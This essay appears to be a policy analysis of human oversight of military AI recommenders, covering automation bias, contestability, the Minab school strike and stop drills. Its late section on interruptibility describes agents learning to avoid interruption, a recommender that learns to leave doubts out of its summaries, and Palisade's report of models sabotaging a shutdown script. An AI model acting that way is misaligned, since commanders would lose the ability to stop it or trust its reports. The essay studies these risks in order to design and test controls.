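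In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 74 studies to test whether people working with AI did better than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When people saw explanations but never learned whether the answers were right, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they also learned the right answers, it did about 0.3 standard deviations better, though the uncertainty range includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may account for the contrast. If feedback is the cause, armed forces will find it hard to provide during war, when outcomes often become known late or not at all. Staff can get prompt feedback in training by replaying past operations.

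Explanations help in some settings. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three experiments in which explanations from a language model were the best form of support for logic problems in words, but not for visual puzzles. This makes sense because a reader can check a written argument step by step. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts who saw an account of an AI's overall logic became better judges of their own ability, and delegated tasks to the AI more often and more effectively. But in an experiment on recognising architectural styles, reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), incorrect explanations left people worse at the task even after the AI was gone.

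Little of this evidence comes from military staff, and a quiz about house styles is very different from a night shift in a targeting cell. Before claiming that its explanations help, a programme should compare officers who see only the recommendation with officers who also see the explanation.

### The case for relying on unexplained systems

Commanders already rely on many things they can't explain. Few officers could derive the equations behind a radar, and doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces pain. If a recommender has passed thousands of demanding tests, withholding it because its recommendations come without reasons could lead to deaths. The experiments above strengthen this argument, because a persuasive explanation may make staff less careful than no explanation.

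But radar operators know that hills block the beam and that heavy rain clutters the screen, and doctors know which patients are likely to bleed on aspirin, even though they may not know why the radar or the drug works. The comparison therefore supports dropping the demand for reasons in some cases, but not the demand that users can foresee failures. An AI recommender can also change several times a year under the same name, while aspirin's composition stays the same.

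Tested reliability and known limits should be enough to justify relying on a recommender where decisions are frequent and similar, results arrive quickly and mistakes do little harm. Forecasting which truck engines need repair is a good example. Predicting where a rocket will land may be another, despite the higher stakes, because engineers can check the predictions on a test range.

When an attack may kill civilians, a commander needs more than a confidence score of 94%. The law of war requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to judge whether the attack is proportionate. To do this, the commander needs to know which images and reports support the claim, how old they are, who is nearby and what the strike would achieve. None of this requires an account of the model's inner workings. Even if nobody understood the network,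 it could still direct an officer to a photograph of the launcher to check.

Reasons also matter when the situation is new, because a track record is then little guide. Before the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 in 1960, the planes had flown over the country for almost four years without a loss. If planning software had recommended another flight based on that record and listed its assumption about how high Soviet missiles could reach, an officer who had just read a report of a better missile would have known which part of the plan to question.

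## Whether staff can contest the recommendations

An officer who spots a doubtful assumption in a plan may still fail to change the plan. There may be no time to check the assumption, or the officer's superiors may not want to hear about it. A recommendation is contestable if staff have the information, time, alternatives and authority to challenge it, and if a sound challenge changes the decision.

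The idea comes from law, where a fair hearing lets people learn the case against them and answer it before somebody who is free to decide either way. The European Union extended this principle to software in its General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. When a computer alone makes certain important decisions about people, such as refusing them credit, they can give their own view, contest the result and demand that a human step in.

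Interface designers took up the idea at about the same time. In 2017 Tad Hirsch and colleagues, who were developing software that scores psychotherapists' sessions, argued that designers should give therapists ways to understand and dispute their scores. People need to understand a score to make much use of a right to dispute it.

The people most affected by a targeting recommendation can't contest it. If a recommender wrongly identifies a truck as carrying rockets, the driver has no chance to correct it. Staff have to object on the driver's behalf, although they won't suffer from the mistake themselves and may be under pressure to work faster.

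### What a challenge requires

A recommender with a "reject" button may still not be contestable. If the software proposes a strike on what it identifies as a rocket launcher, and an analyst suspects it is a grain lorry, she can press the button, but she needs much more than that to make a good case against the strike.

A staff officer who wants to contest a label needs to know what it is based on, such as the images, their age and any doubts others have recorded. If her screen shows just "launcher, 94%", she can dispute it only with a hunch. An explanation from the system helps only if it gives the actual reasons for the label.

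A staff officer contesting a recommendation needs independent evidence. The file may list three reports of a launcher, but if two were copied from the first, there was only one sighting. Testers can trace each report back to the sensor or person it came from and count those sources instead of the reports. A new drone pass would add more evidence than a second AI model's output, because the second model might share the first one's mistakes.

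An analyst with no alternative to offer may accept a weak recommendation because the commander wants a launcher destroyed by noon. Three options don't solve this if all three are ways of destroying the same lorry, which the system has mistaken for the launcher. Testers can set a problem in which every option the system offers depends on the same mistake, then see whether staff produce a different option in time.

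The time allowed for reviewing a recommendation can be misleading unless it is compared with the time needed to get the relevant evidence. If an analyst has five minutes and the new drone pass that would settle the question takes 20, she can't use that evidence, even if five minutes looks generous in a report.

A staff member has the authority to contest a recommendation if she can put the target on hold herself, or quickly reach someone who can, without harming her career. Standing orders also affect whether she can contest it. *What is Human in Judgment?* points out that if procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation, not from an individual's automation bias.

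Finally, a staff member's challenge has to be able to affect the decision. If a command logs every objection and then strikes anyway, its staff can't contest the recommendations. The standard is that sound objections usually succeed, not that all of them do, since many will be wrong. Testers can measure this only in cases where they know the right answer.

### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?*, by Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin, provides the best direct evidence on how future officers treat machine advice. In an experiment in May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point tried to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

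Participants identified each aircraft by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with a time limit of ten or seven seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer, received advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and then kept or changed their answer. In some rounds they received no advice. They were told that the adviser either had been extensively tested and trained for these conditions or was still undergoing testing and training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

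The researchers measured automation bias and algorithm aversion using only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when they received it (adjusted for background and skill) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
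| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed their answer when told the adviser was well tested (AI or human, all rounds) | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer when told the adviser was still being tested (AI or human, all rounds) | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to follow wrong advice. The adjusted figures are more useful to a commander because they show how often people follow the machine's advice when it is wrong. For cadets, the 95% interval is 4.4% to 12.1%.

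The figures for rejecting correct advice probably don't measure algorithm aversion. The advice was correct in about half the rounds, so 229 rejections in 516 rounds would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. These cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so most of them probably had the right answer already and had nothing to change. According to the paper, the analysis covered advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, yet 516 is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519). If the count includes people who already agreed with the AI, it can't support the paper's conclusion that aversion was far more common than automation bias.

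The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as well tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as those in its text, so the ratio is safer to use than the rates themselves.) The researchers reasonably infer from this that cadets pay attention to evidence about reliability. But the advice was no more accurate when the adviser was described as well tested. A sentence about testing changed how much cadets relied on the advice, so an armed force that tells its staff a recommender has "passed testing" will probably change their behaviour even if the tests were poor.

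The experiment has several limits. The cadets were volunteers, 236 of the 529 invited, and had not yet served as officers. They faced no danger and had everything they needed in one picture, whereas a targeting officer may need to consult several databases. Chatbots became common in the three years between the two surveys. The civilians got only 52% of the practice aircraft right, little better than guessing, and the statistical adjustment may not fully correct for that. The experiment didn't test whether West Point's training caused the difference. Horowitz said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

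Two features of the design probably made wrong advice easier to resist than it would be in a headquarters. Participants had to answer before they saw the advice, while a targeting officer usually sees the machine's proposal first. The advice was also wrong about half the time. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. As a recommender improves, users may therefore catch a smaller share of its remaining errors.

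Rates from other settings can be far higher than the cadets' 8.3%. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research in which people accepted 60% to 80% of automated recommendations even when these were demonstrably wrong. This gap is a good reason for an armed force to measure its own staff on its own system.

### Patriot in 2003 and the USS Vincennes in 1988

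Automation bias and algorithm aversion can both lead to deaths. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the jet's identification transponder had probably failed. A British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They lacked the communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the airspace, and their training had concentrated on generic threats instead of on spotting false alarms. Less than two weeks later, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misidentified it as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

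The crew of the US cruiser Vincennes made the opposite error on 3 July 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. Crew members nevertheless reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The large displays didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to work it out by comparing successive altitude readings. One officer warned that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand in acknowledgement, and the ship later fired.

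*What is Human in Judgment?* presents the Vincennes incident as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. The inquiry's findings support the slightly weaker claim that Aegis held the right data, but people had to interpret them and did so wrongly under great stress.

Training crews to be more sceptical of their machines might have saved the Tornado's crew, but it would not have helped the passengers on Flight 655. The operators in both cases needed a quick way to check their beliefs against separate evidence. The two cases can't show which error is more common, because nobody keeps a similar record of the times when crews were right to trust a machine or to overrule it.

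### Why rejection rates prove little

How often staff reject recommendations does not show how well they judge them, though armed forces may be tempted to report it as evidence of critical thinking. Suppose a recommender makes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are wrong, and two staffs each review all of them and reject 100. One staff could catch all 50 errors while the other catches none.

| | Staff A, rejecting at random | Staff B, rejecting with skill |
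|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals rejected | 5 of 50 (10%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Right proposals rejected | 95 of 950 (10%) | 60 of 950 (6.3%) |
| Errors let through | 45 | 10 |

Both staffs have the same rejection rate, but Staff A lets through more than four times as many errors. A better measure is the share of wrong proposals a staff rejects minus the share of right ones it rejects. This is about 74 percentage points for Staff B and zero for Staff A. It would also be zero for a staff that rejected everything or nothing.

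Changes in the rejection rate are just as hard to interpret. Richard and colleagues note that approval rates rise when a system becomes more reliable, but also when approval becomes routine. They therefore want armed forces to measure when operators reject recommendations and to document why. The reasons would help testers see whether staff had looked at the evidence, but a record of rejections would not include errors that nobody noticed.

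Testers can check whether staff catch wrong recommendations by inserting some on purpose, a method called seeding errors. Airport security has long tested screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. For a recommender, testers could take the errors from its own earlier failures, such as relying on an old position report or treating a building as a warehouse after it had become a clinic. They should also include correct recommendations that look odd, or staff could score well by rejecting anything unusual. Seeded errors belong in exercises and replays of past operations, because a missed one in a live targeting queue could kill someone.

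The seeded errors also have to be rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched simulated baggage pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. A test in which every third recommendation is wrong will therefore tend to make staff look more alert than they would be in normal operations. Keeping errors realistically rare makes the test long, since 50 errors at a rate of 5% require 1,000 recommendations. Even then, if staff catch 40 of the 50, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate is about 66% to 90%.

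Testers should follow each seeded error through to the decision. In a test with 50 of them, staff might notice 40, report 30 to someone who could stop the strike, and stop 18. A report that recorded only what staff noticed would show a catch rate of 80%, although 64% of the wrong strikes would have gone ahead. Better displays or training might help with the ten errors that nobody noticed. The ten that people noticed but didn't report suggest that junior staff are afraid to speak up or don't know whom to call. The 12 strikes that commanders approved despite being warned suggest a problem with the commanders.

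### Review time in the Iran campaign

Kane and Chaudhry report roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. A single reviewer would have had about 86 seconds for each (86,400 seconds / 1,000).

This figure is often a poor guide to how carefully people looked. A large command has many reviewers working in parallel, and the number it needs depends on how long a proper check takes:

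reviewers at work = targets per hour × hours per review

If comparing a target with recent imagery and other reports takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets a day requires about 21 analysts at any moment, or 42 in two 12-hour shifts, which is a modest number for a war. Analysts may also have studied many of the targets for years beforehand. But extra analysts don't give more time to a commander who personally approves every target. That commander would also have less time per target than the daily average during busy periods. If half of the targets had arrived in the first four hours, the commander would have had 29 seconds for each.

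The pace over longer periods was lower. In *AI at war in Iran*, Harding (2026) reports 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days, or one every 173 seconds. Kane and Chaudhry's total of 13,000 strikes in 38 days is about one every four minutes. They also cite a book on Project Maven for the claim that the programme has since sped up targeting to 5,000 targets in a day. At that rate, checking each target for half an hour would occupy more than 100 reviewers around the clock.

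Central Command doesn't appear to have published how many people reviewed the targets, how long they took or how many they rejected. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that "the final decision is always made by a human", according to Harding. Even if that is true of every strike, it shows only that someone could have rejected the recommendation. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

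### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the campaign, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths, while Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, including 168 children. A preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Air Force Times reports that the school had its own website and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. News accounts of the preliminary inquiry, as summarised by Just Security, attribute the strike to an outdated Defense Intelligence Agency entry that still coded the site as a military target.

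An analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in 2019, but the note was in a system that didn't communicate with the targeting database, according to The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that databases also carried warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. These accounts rely on unnamed people, and by July 2026 the Pentagon had not released its investigation.

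AI's role in the strike on the school was still in dispute in July. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials acknowledged that the Pentagon relied on Maven in the campaign, but that doesn't show that the software proposed the school as a target. Central Command declined to comment when reporters asked whether AI had a role in the strike (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Officials told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause, according to Gizmodo (2026).

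In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former officials and other interviewees blamed the people who compile target lists and study satellite photographs. They thought the base had probably been on a list that the US military had built up over decades. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the day or two before the strike, but would have had little reason to doubt the entry unless they compared new pictures with old ones. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. This is plausible for a system that searches the internet and compares images, but a recommender that relies on the same outdated database would repeat the error.

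Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) objects that asking whether an AI misidentified the school is too narrow. It argues that AI can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement, even if it didn't create the faulty intelligence. This is compatible with Albergotti's account, since people could have made the original error and much faster target processing could have left others with less opportunity to correct it. The public evidence as of July supported the claim that people made the error fairly well. It didn't settle whether faster processing made the error harder to correct, because nobody had shown that AI created the rush that Cohen's sources described.

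If the reports about the 2019 note and the database warnings are right, people raised sound doubts that did not change the decision. A reject button would not have helped reviewers who never saw the note, and commanders who had already bypassed one warning might have bypassed another. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), US forces had improved their safeguards before this war by using several intelligence sources, teams that advised on the civilian environment and a legal check of each target. An exercise could test whether such safeguards still work at wartime speed. Testers would place a few outdated entries among the targets, put the corrections in a separate system, and see whether they reached the person approving the strike.

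### Possible remedies

A commander could require staff to commit to a judgement before they see the recommendation. In a 2021 experiment on choosing meals with fewer carbohydrates, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs that made people think before using an AI's advice, including one that asked for their own answer first. Taken together, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they liked the designs less.

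In a 2022 study of veterinary radiologists, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Committing first may therefore replace some automation bias with algorithm aversion, so a trial has to count both the wrong recommendations staff accept and the correct ones they reject. Committing first also takes a lot of work, since staff have to assess each target from scratch. A headquarters could require it for strikes near civilians and for a random sample of other strikes.

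Another remedy is to assign someone to argue against the recommendation. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat recommend this kind of red-teaming within commands, along with written records of commanders' reasoning, but they offer arguments for it rather than trial results. A 2001 study by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. They found that sincere dissenters prompted more original thinking in others than people assigned to disagree. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israel's military intelligence created a unit to challenge prevailing assessments, but Hamas still took the country by surprise in October 2023. An assigned challenger would probably be more useful with separate sources of evidence and the authority to put a target on hold until someone answers the objection.

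Limits on workload have better support, though most of the evidence comes from people supervising vehicles and robots. Richard and colleagues cite studies in which oversight got worse when one operator had to monitor several machines under time pressure. The time available was one of the strongest predictors of how well operators took over, and it often mattered more than their experience. Richard and colleagues also describe a scenario in which a system continuously reassigns tasks. The software's output determines how many items each officer has to watch, so officers have the least time when the fighting is most intense. A limit would reverse this by holding proposals in a queue until somebody was free to review them.

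Testers can find a suitable limit on proposals per hour by giving the same staff 10, 20 and 40 an hour, with the same share of planted errors each time. If the staff catch 80% of the errors at 10 an hour, 77% at 20 and 45% at 40, the limit should be near 20. Testers could assess the other remedies by comparing staffs with and without each one. No public trial of this kind with a fielded military recommender appears to exist, so for now armed forces would adopt these measures largely on evidence from other fields.

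### The cost in speed

Contesting a recommendation takes time, and in war delay also leads to deaths. A launcher that escapes while an analyst waits for a drone may fire on a city. Staff can also make the results worse by contesting badly, as Staff A did when it rejected 95 correct proposals to stop five wrong ones.

Whether checking a recommendation is worth the delay depends on what a wrong strike would hit. Suppose a recommender proposes 100 strikes on vehicles and five are wrong. A ten-minute check catches four of these errors, but ten of the 95 real targets drive away in the meantime. The check is worthwhile if one wrong strike is worse than losing two and a half real targets. A commander would probably accept the delay if the wrong strikes might hit buses, but perhaps not if they would hit empty trucks in a desert.

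The objection is much weaker for buildings. The compound in Minab couldn't move, and if Albergotti's sources are right, it had been on a target list for years. Checking such a site shortly before a war might delay one strike or remove it from the opening attack, which can be a real military disadvantage because surprise is lost afterwards. But staff could have done most of the checking long before it became urgent.

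Speed is a much better argument for limiting debate in air defence, where a crew may have less than a minute before a missile arrives. The crew and their commanders therefore have to challenge the system beforehand, by questioning its rules for classifying aircraft and practising with false alarms. They also have to agree in advance on which contacts it must never engage without confirmation from a second source.

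## Whether commanders can interrupt the system

Rules agreed in advance protect a crew only while the system behaves roughly as the crew expected. If a recommender starts giving bad advice during a fight, the commander may want to stop the whole system. The system is interruptible if people can stop it and whatever it has set in motion before harm is done, and can carry on without it.

By the time commanders interrupt a system that only advises, people have usually acted on its earlier recommendations, so staff have to do more than turn away from the screen. They have to stop new recommendations, including those from agents running on a laptop that has lost its connection. They also have to withdraw orders based on earlier recommendations, such as orders to fire, divert drones or reserve ammunition. And they have to continue the mission without the system, perhaps with paper maps and a radio.

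Rejecting a recommendation removes one item from the list, but the next item may contain the same fault. A weapon that is switched off usually does no further harm, but switching off a recommender does not cancel orders already given. If a commander switches off a recommender at noon, a battery that received its orders at 11:55 will still fire at 12:05 unless someone tells it not to. The battery's crew may not know that software proposed the target.

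### The timing condition

An interruption prevents harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect < time until the harm is irreversible

Suppose a commander approves a rocket strike that will launch in 90 seconds. After 60 seconds, an analyst notices that the position report it relies on is an hour old. She needs 30 seconds to reach an officer who can order a stop, and the order takes another 20 to reach the battery. It arrives 110 seconds after the approval, 20 seconds after the rocket has launched. If the analyst could order the stop herself, it would arrive after 80 seconds, ten seconds before launch.

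A fault can take far longer than a minute to notice. If it shows up only in the results of strikes, an alarm may need days of scored outcomes to detect it. Many orders will be irreversible by then, even with a faster stop button.

The average stop time can meet the deadline even when many stops are late. Suppose testers run 100 drills against the 90-second deadline, and 90 stops take 60 seconds while ten take 200. The mean is 74 seconds, but one stop in ten comes too late. The problem grows with the number of units. If a stop has to reach ten batteries, and each independently has a 90% chance of halting in time, all ten will do so only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

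Research on partly automated cars shows how much the time drivers need to take back control can vary. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on the subject in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. In one large set of results, study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Within studies, a minority of drivers typically took much longer than the rest. In a 2022 experiment, *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers needed 3.89 seconds on average to regain control after pressing a button, but the slowest needed 21.20 seconds.

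Software may also alert people too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* (2025) describes road tests in which two cars prompted the driver to take over only about half a second before drifting out of their lanes. An average driver would have needed another two seconds.

A headquarters works in minutes, so these figures don't transfer directly, but its slowest stops could well be as far from its average. Designers can allow for slow stops by adding a delay between approval and execution. In the driving studies where Liang and colleagues could calculate the difference, the recommended warning time exceeded the average takeover time by about six seconds, which is more than double the takeover time itself. They also found that drivers may treat a very early warning as a false alarm. In war, the target may also leave during a long delay.

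### How a good record makes stopping harder

The more reliable a recommender is, the less prepared its users may be to do without it, partly because they watch it less closely. Richard and colleagues cite research showing that operators who only monitor a system are slower to notice its failures and then need time to work out what is happening.

Staffs also shrink. Suppose 20 planners produce 40 plans a day by hand, and a year after a successful recommender arrives, five planners approve 200 plans a day. If the system stops, those five can write only ten plans a day by hand, or 5% of what the force now expects, even if they have kept all their skills. Unwritten checks disappear as well. In one scenario from Richard and colleagues, an orchestrating agent takes over the coordination that staff officers used to do by talking to one another, so the checking they did in those conversations no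 longer happens.

Other software also comes to depend on the recommender's output. A supply program may read its target list to decide where to send ammunition, and a drone scheduler may read the supply plan. Civilian outages show how far such effects can spread. *When nobody checks the work* (Roda, 2026) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration halted all departing flights nationwide for over four hours in November, a day after Microsoft's cloud office services went down worldwide for about a day. Neither failure has been linked to AI. In both cases, a routine change caused a problem that existing safeguards didn't contain.

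### Experiments on losing the automation

Psychologists were studying how people return to manual work long before language models existed. A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but left people less aware of the situation and worse at taking over when the automation failed.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested how well 204 students took over when automation failed in simulated air traffic control. For half of them, software resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself. For the other half, it only highlighted aircraft that might conflict. A recommender falls between the two versions, because it proposes an action but doesn't carry it out. Both versions missed six of 30 conflicts. The students whose software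 acted alone fixed a similar share of the missed conflicts but took 12.1 seconds longer.

Students also missed more conflicts when they were busier than usual. Each extra point of workload, on a ten-point scale, reduced the odds of fixing a missed conflict by a factor of about 1.75. An earlier experiment by the same group found no effect of workload, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

Even a few minutes of AI help can affect how well people perform without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant for 12 problems with fractions, then removed it without warning. On the next three problems, they got 57% right, compared with 74% for people who had never had the assistant. This comparison was flawed because the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early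 problems, which removed more weak participants from the unassisted group. In a second experiment, the researchers screened everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

In that second experiment, people who mostly asked the assistant for answers later got 65% right, while those who asked for hints got 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the gap may reflect differences between the people more than the way they used it. Still, a recommender normally supplies answers, which is the kind of use that went with the lower score.

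*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people solving logic puzzles later did worse without AI than their performance with it had suggested. Planning well with a recommender therefore doesn't show that a headquarters can plan well without one.

It is less clear whether skills fade over months. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that recent experiments don't by themselves establish lasting skill loss. The best field evidence, from doctors who search the bowel for growths, is conflicting. In a Polish study described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), 19 experienced doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without randomisation, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

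Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2026). They found no loss of skill. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both studies included so few doctors that an armed force can't assume either that its planners will keep their skills or that they will lose them.

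### Stop drills and manual periods

It can measure this, along with the rest of interruptibility, in exercises:

| Test | What testers do | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced stop | Insert a serious fault during the busiest hour | Time to notice, to decide and to take effect |
| Broken communications | Cut the links to some units, then order a stop | Which units carry on, and for how long |
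| Recall | Withdraw tasks that the system has already issued | Tasks halted in time, halted late or overlooked |
| Forged stop | Send a false order to stop | Whether staff obey it, and how much checking delays real stops |
| Manual period | Remove the system without warning for a day or more | Output and errors, compared with a staff that never had it |

Testers should insert a fault for staff to discover, because a drill that starts with an order to stop leaves out the time it takes to notice a problem. They should report the mean stopping time, the slowest times and the share of stops that beat the deadline. By the earlier calculation for success rates, 59 independent drills without a late stop would support a claim that at least 95% of stops happen in time. One headquarters would struggle to run that many drills, but several could share them.

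The drill with broken communications should test two designs under the same jamming: one in which units carry on until someone tells them to stop, and one in which their orders lapse unless headquarters renews them, say every ten minutes. If orders lapse, a unit that has lost its radio will stop by itself, but an enemy can also halt an attack by jamming communications.

Suppose that in a recall drill, the system's output has led to 30 tasks before the stop. Staff halt 22 in time and five too late. They never find the other three, because a supply program created them from that output. Richard and colleagues want corrections to reach every dependent part of a system within the time the mission allows, and warn that damage builds up before all copies acknowledge the change. They describe methods for tracing actions back to the records that authorised them, so that people can reverse the right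 ones. These methods work only if the system keeps such records from the start.

The experiments by Liu and colleagues are a good model for the manual period. They removed the tool without warning, then gave the same problems to people who had used it and people who had not. The manual period should last long enough for staff to use up the plans the system left behind. Comparing a staff only with its own assisted performance would mix up two effects, the loss of a useful tool and the loss of skill. Comparing it with a staff that never had the tool would separate them, but such staffs are becoming harder to find as Maven spreads. An armed force should therefore record how well its staffs work by hand before it issues a recommender to everyone.

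The Department of Defense manual requires testers to consider whether a system is "governable", which includes the ability to disengage or deactivate it when it behaves in unintended ways. The manual's procedures set no time limit for doing so and don't require stop drills or a period of manual operation. Richard and colleagues don't assess human supervision in detail because testing it requires experiments on people, which their review didn't cover.

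### Systems that learn from being stopped

A system that keeps learning could come to affect how often people stop it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gave this problem its first formal treatment for repeated interruptions. In its main example, a warehouse robot receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and then the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside to protect it, so it receives no reward. Ignoring travel time, outdoor work therefore yields an average reward of only 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which the operator did not intend.

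Orseau and Armstrong require that an agent learn to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. It then gains nothing from avoiding interruption or from provoking it. Whether an agent meets this condition depends on how it learns. Two standard methods estimate the value of an action in slightly different ways:

Q-learning: reward now + γ × value of the best action available next

Sarsa: reward now + γ × value of the action actually taken next

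Here γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. If an operator forces the agent to take a poor action next, Sarsa's estimate falls, and the agent learns to avoid situations where people step in. Q-learning's estimate doesn't change, because it uses the best action whether or not the agent took it. A small change fixes Sarsa's estimate by using the action the agent would have chosen by itself.

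The proofs describe only long-run behaviour, and they require that a stop command sometimes fail early in training so that the agent can explore enough. No commander would accept such failures in the field, so this training belongs in simulation. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether policy-search methods, the family used in most reinforcement learning of language models, can be made safe in this way.

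Halting tasks can bias a recommender whose developers retrain it on records of its own use. Suppose a completed task scores 1 and a halted task scores 0. Staff halt 30% of tasks when the summary mentions a doubtful sighting, and 10% when it doesn't. Summaries that mention doubts then score 0.7 on average and the others 0.9, so retraining will favour leaving the doubts out. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the halted tasks from the records is also likely to introduce a bias. If developers instead score only the tasks that staff let through, the system could raise its score by prompting staff to halt hard cases. After each retraining, testers should check whether the system reports doubts as often as before on the same cases.

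The theory matters much less for a planning tool that answers questions with a fixed model and no memory, because it can't learn from being stopped. The practical problems with such a tool are recall and manual work. Agents that carry out long tasks are harder to classify, because their original training may have rewarded finishing the job. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that some language models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. The stop mechanism should therefore run on software that the agent can't edit, and testers should check that it works while the agent is mid-task.

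### When stopping is more dangerous than continuing

Officers may object that stopping the system in mid-battle could kill more people than the fault that prompted the stop. For example, a battalion might be crossing a river at night while artillery follows a firing schedule that the recommender drew up. If someone then halts everything, the guns fall silent with half the battalion in the water. Air-defence crews could be in even more danger, because missiles keep arriving while the crews switch to manual operation.

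This is a good argument against a single button that freezes everything, but interruption doesn't have to mean freezing. In Orseau and Armstrong's framework, an interrupted agent switches to a behavior people have chosen, such as stepping back from a cliff edge. A headquarters could likewise choose a fallback for each kind of task. The guns would complete the schedule that covers the crossing but accept no new targets from the system, while supply convoys would wait at the next safe halt.

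Each fallback needs testing in the same scenarios as the recommender, because it may have faults too. The firing schedule might contain the error that prompted the stop, and so might an earlier version of the software. A fallback that works on a quiet night may also fail when five brigades switch to voice radio at once.

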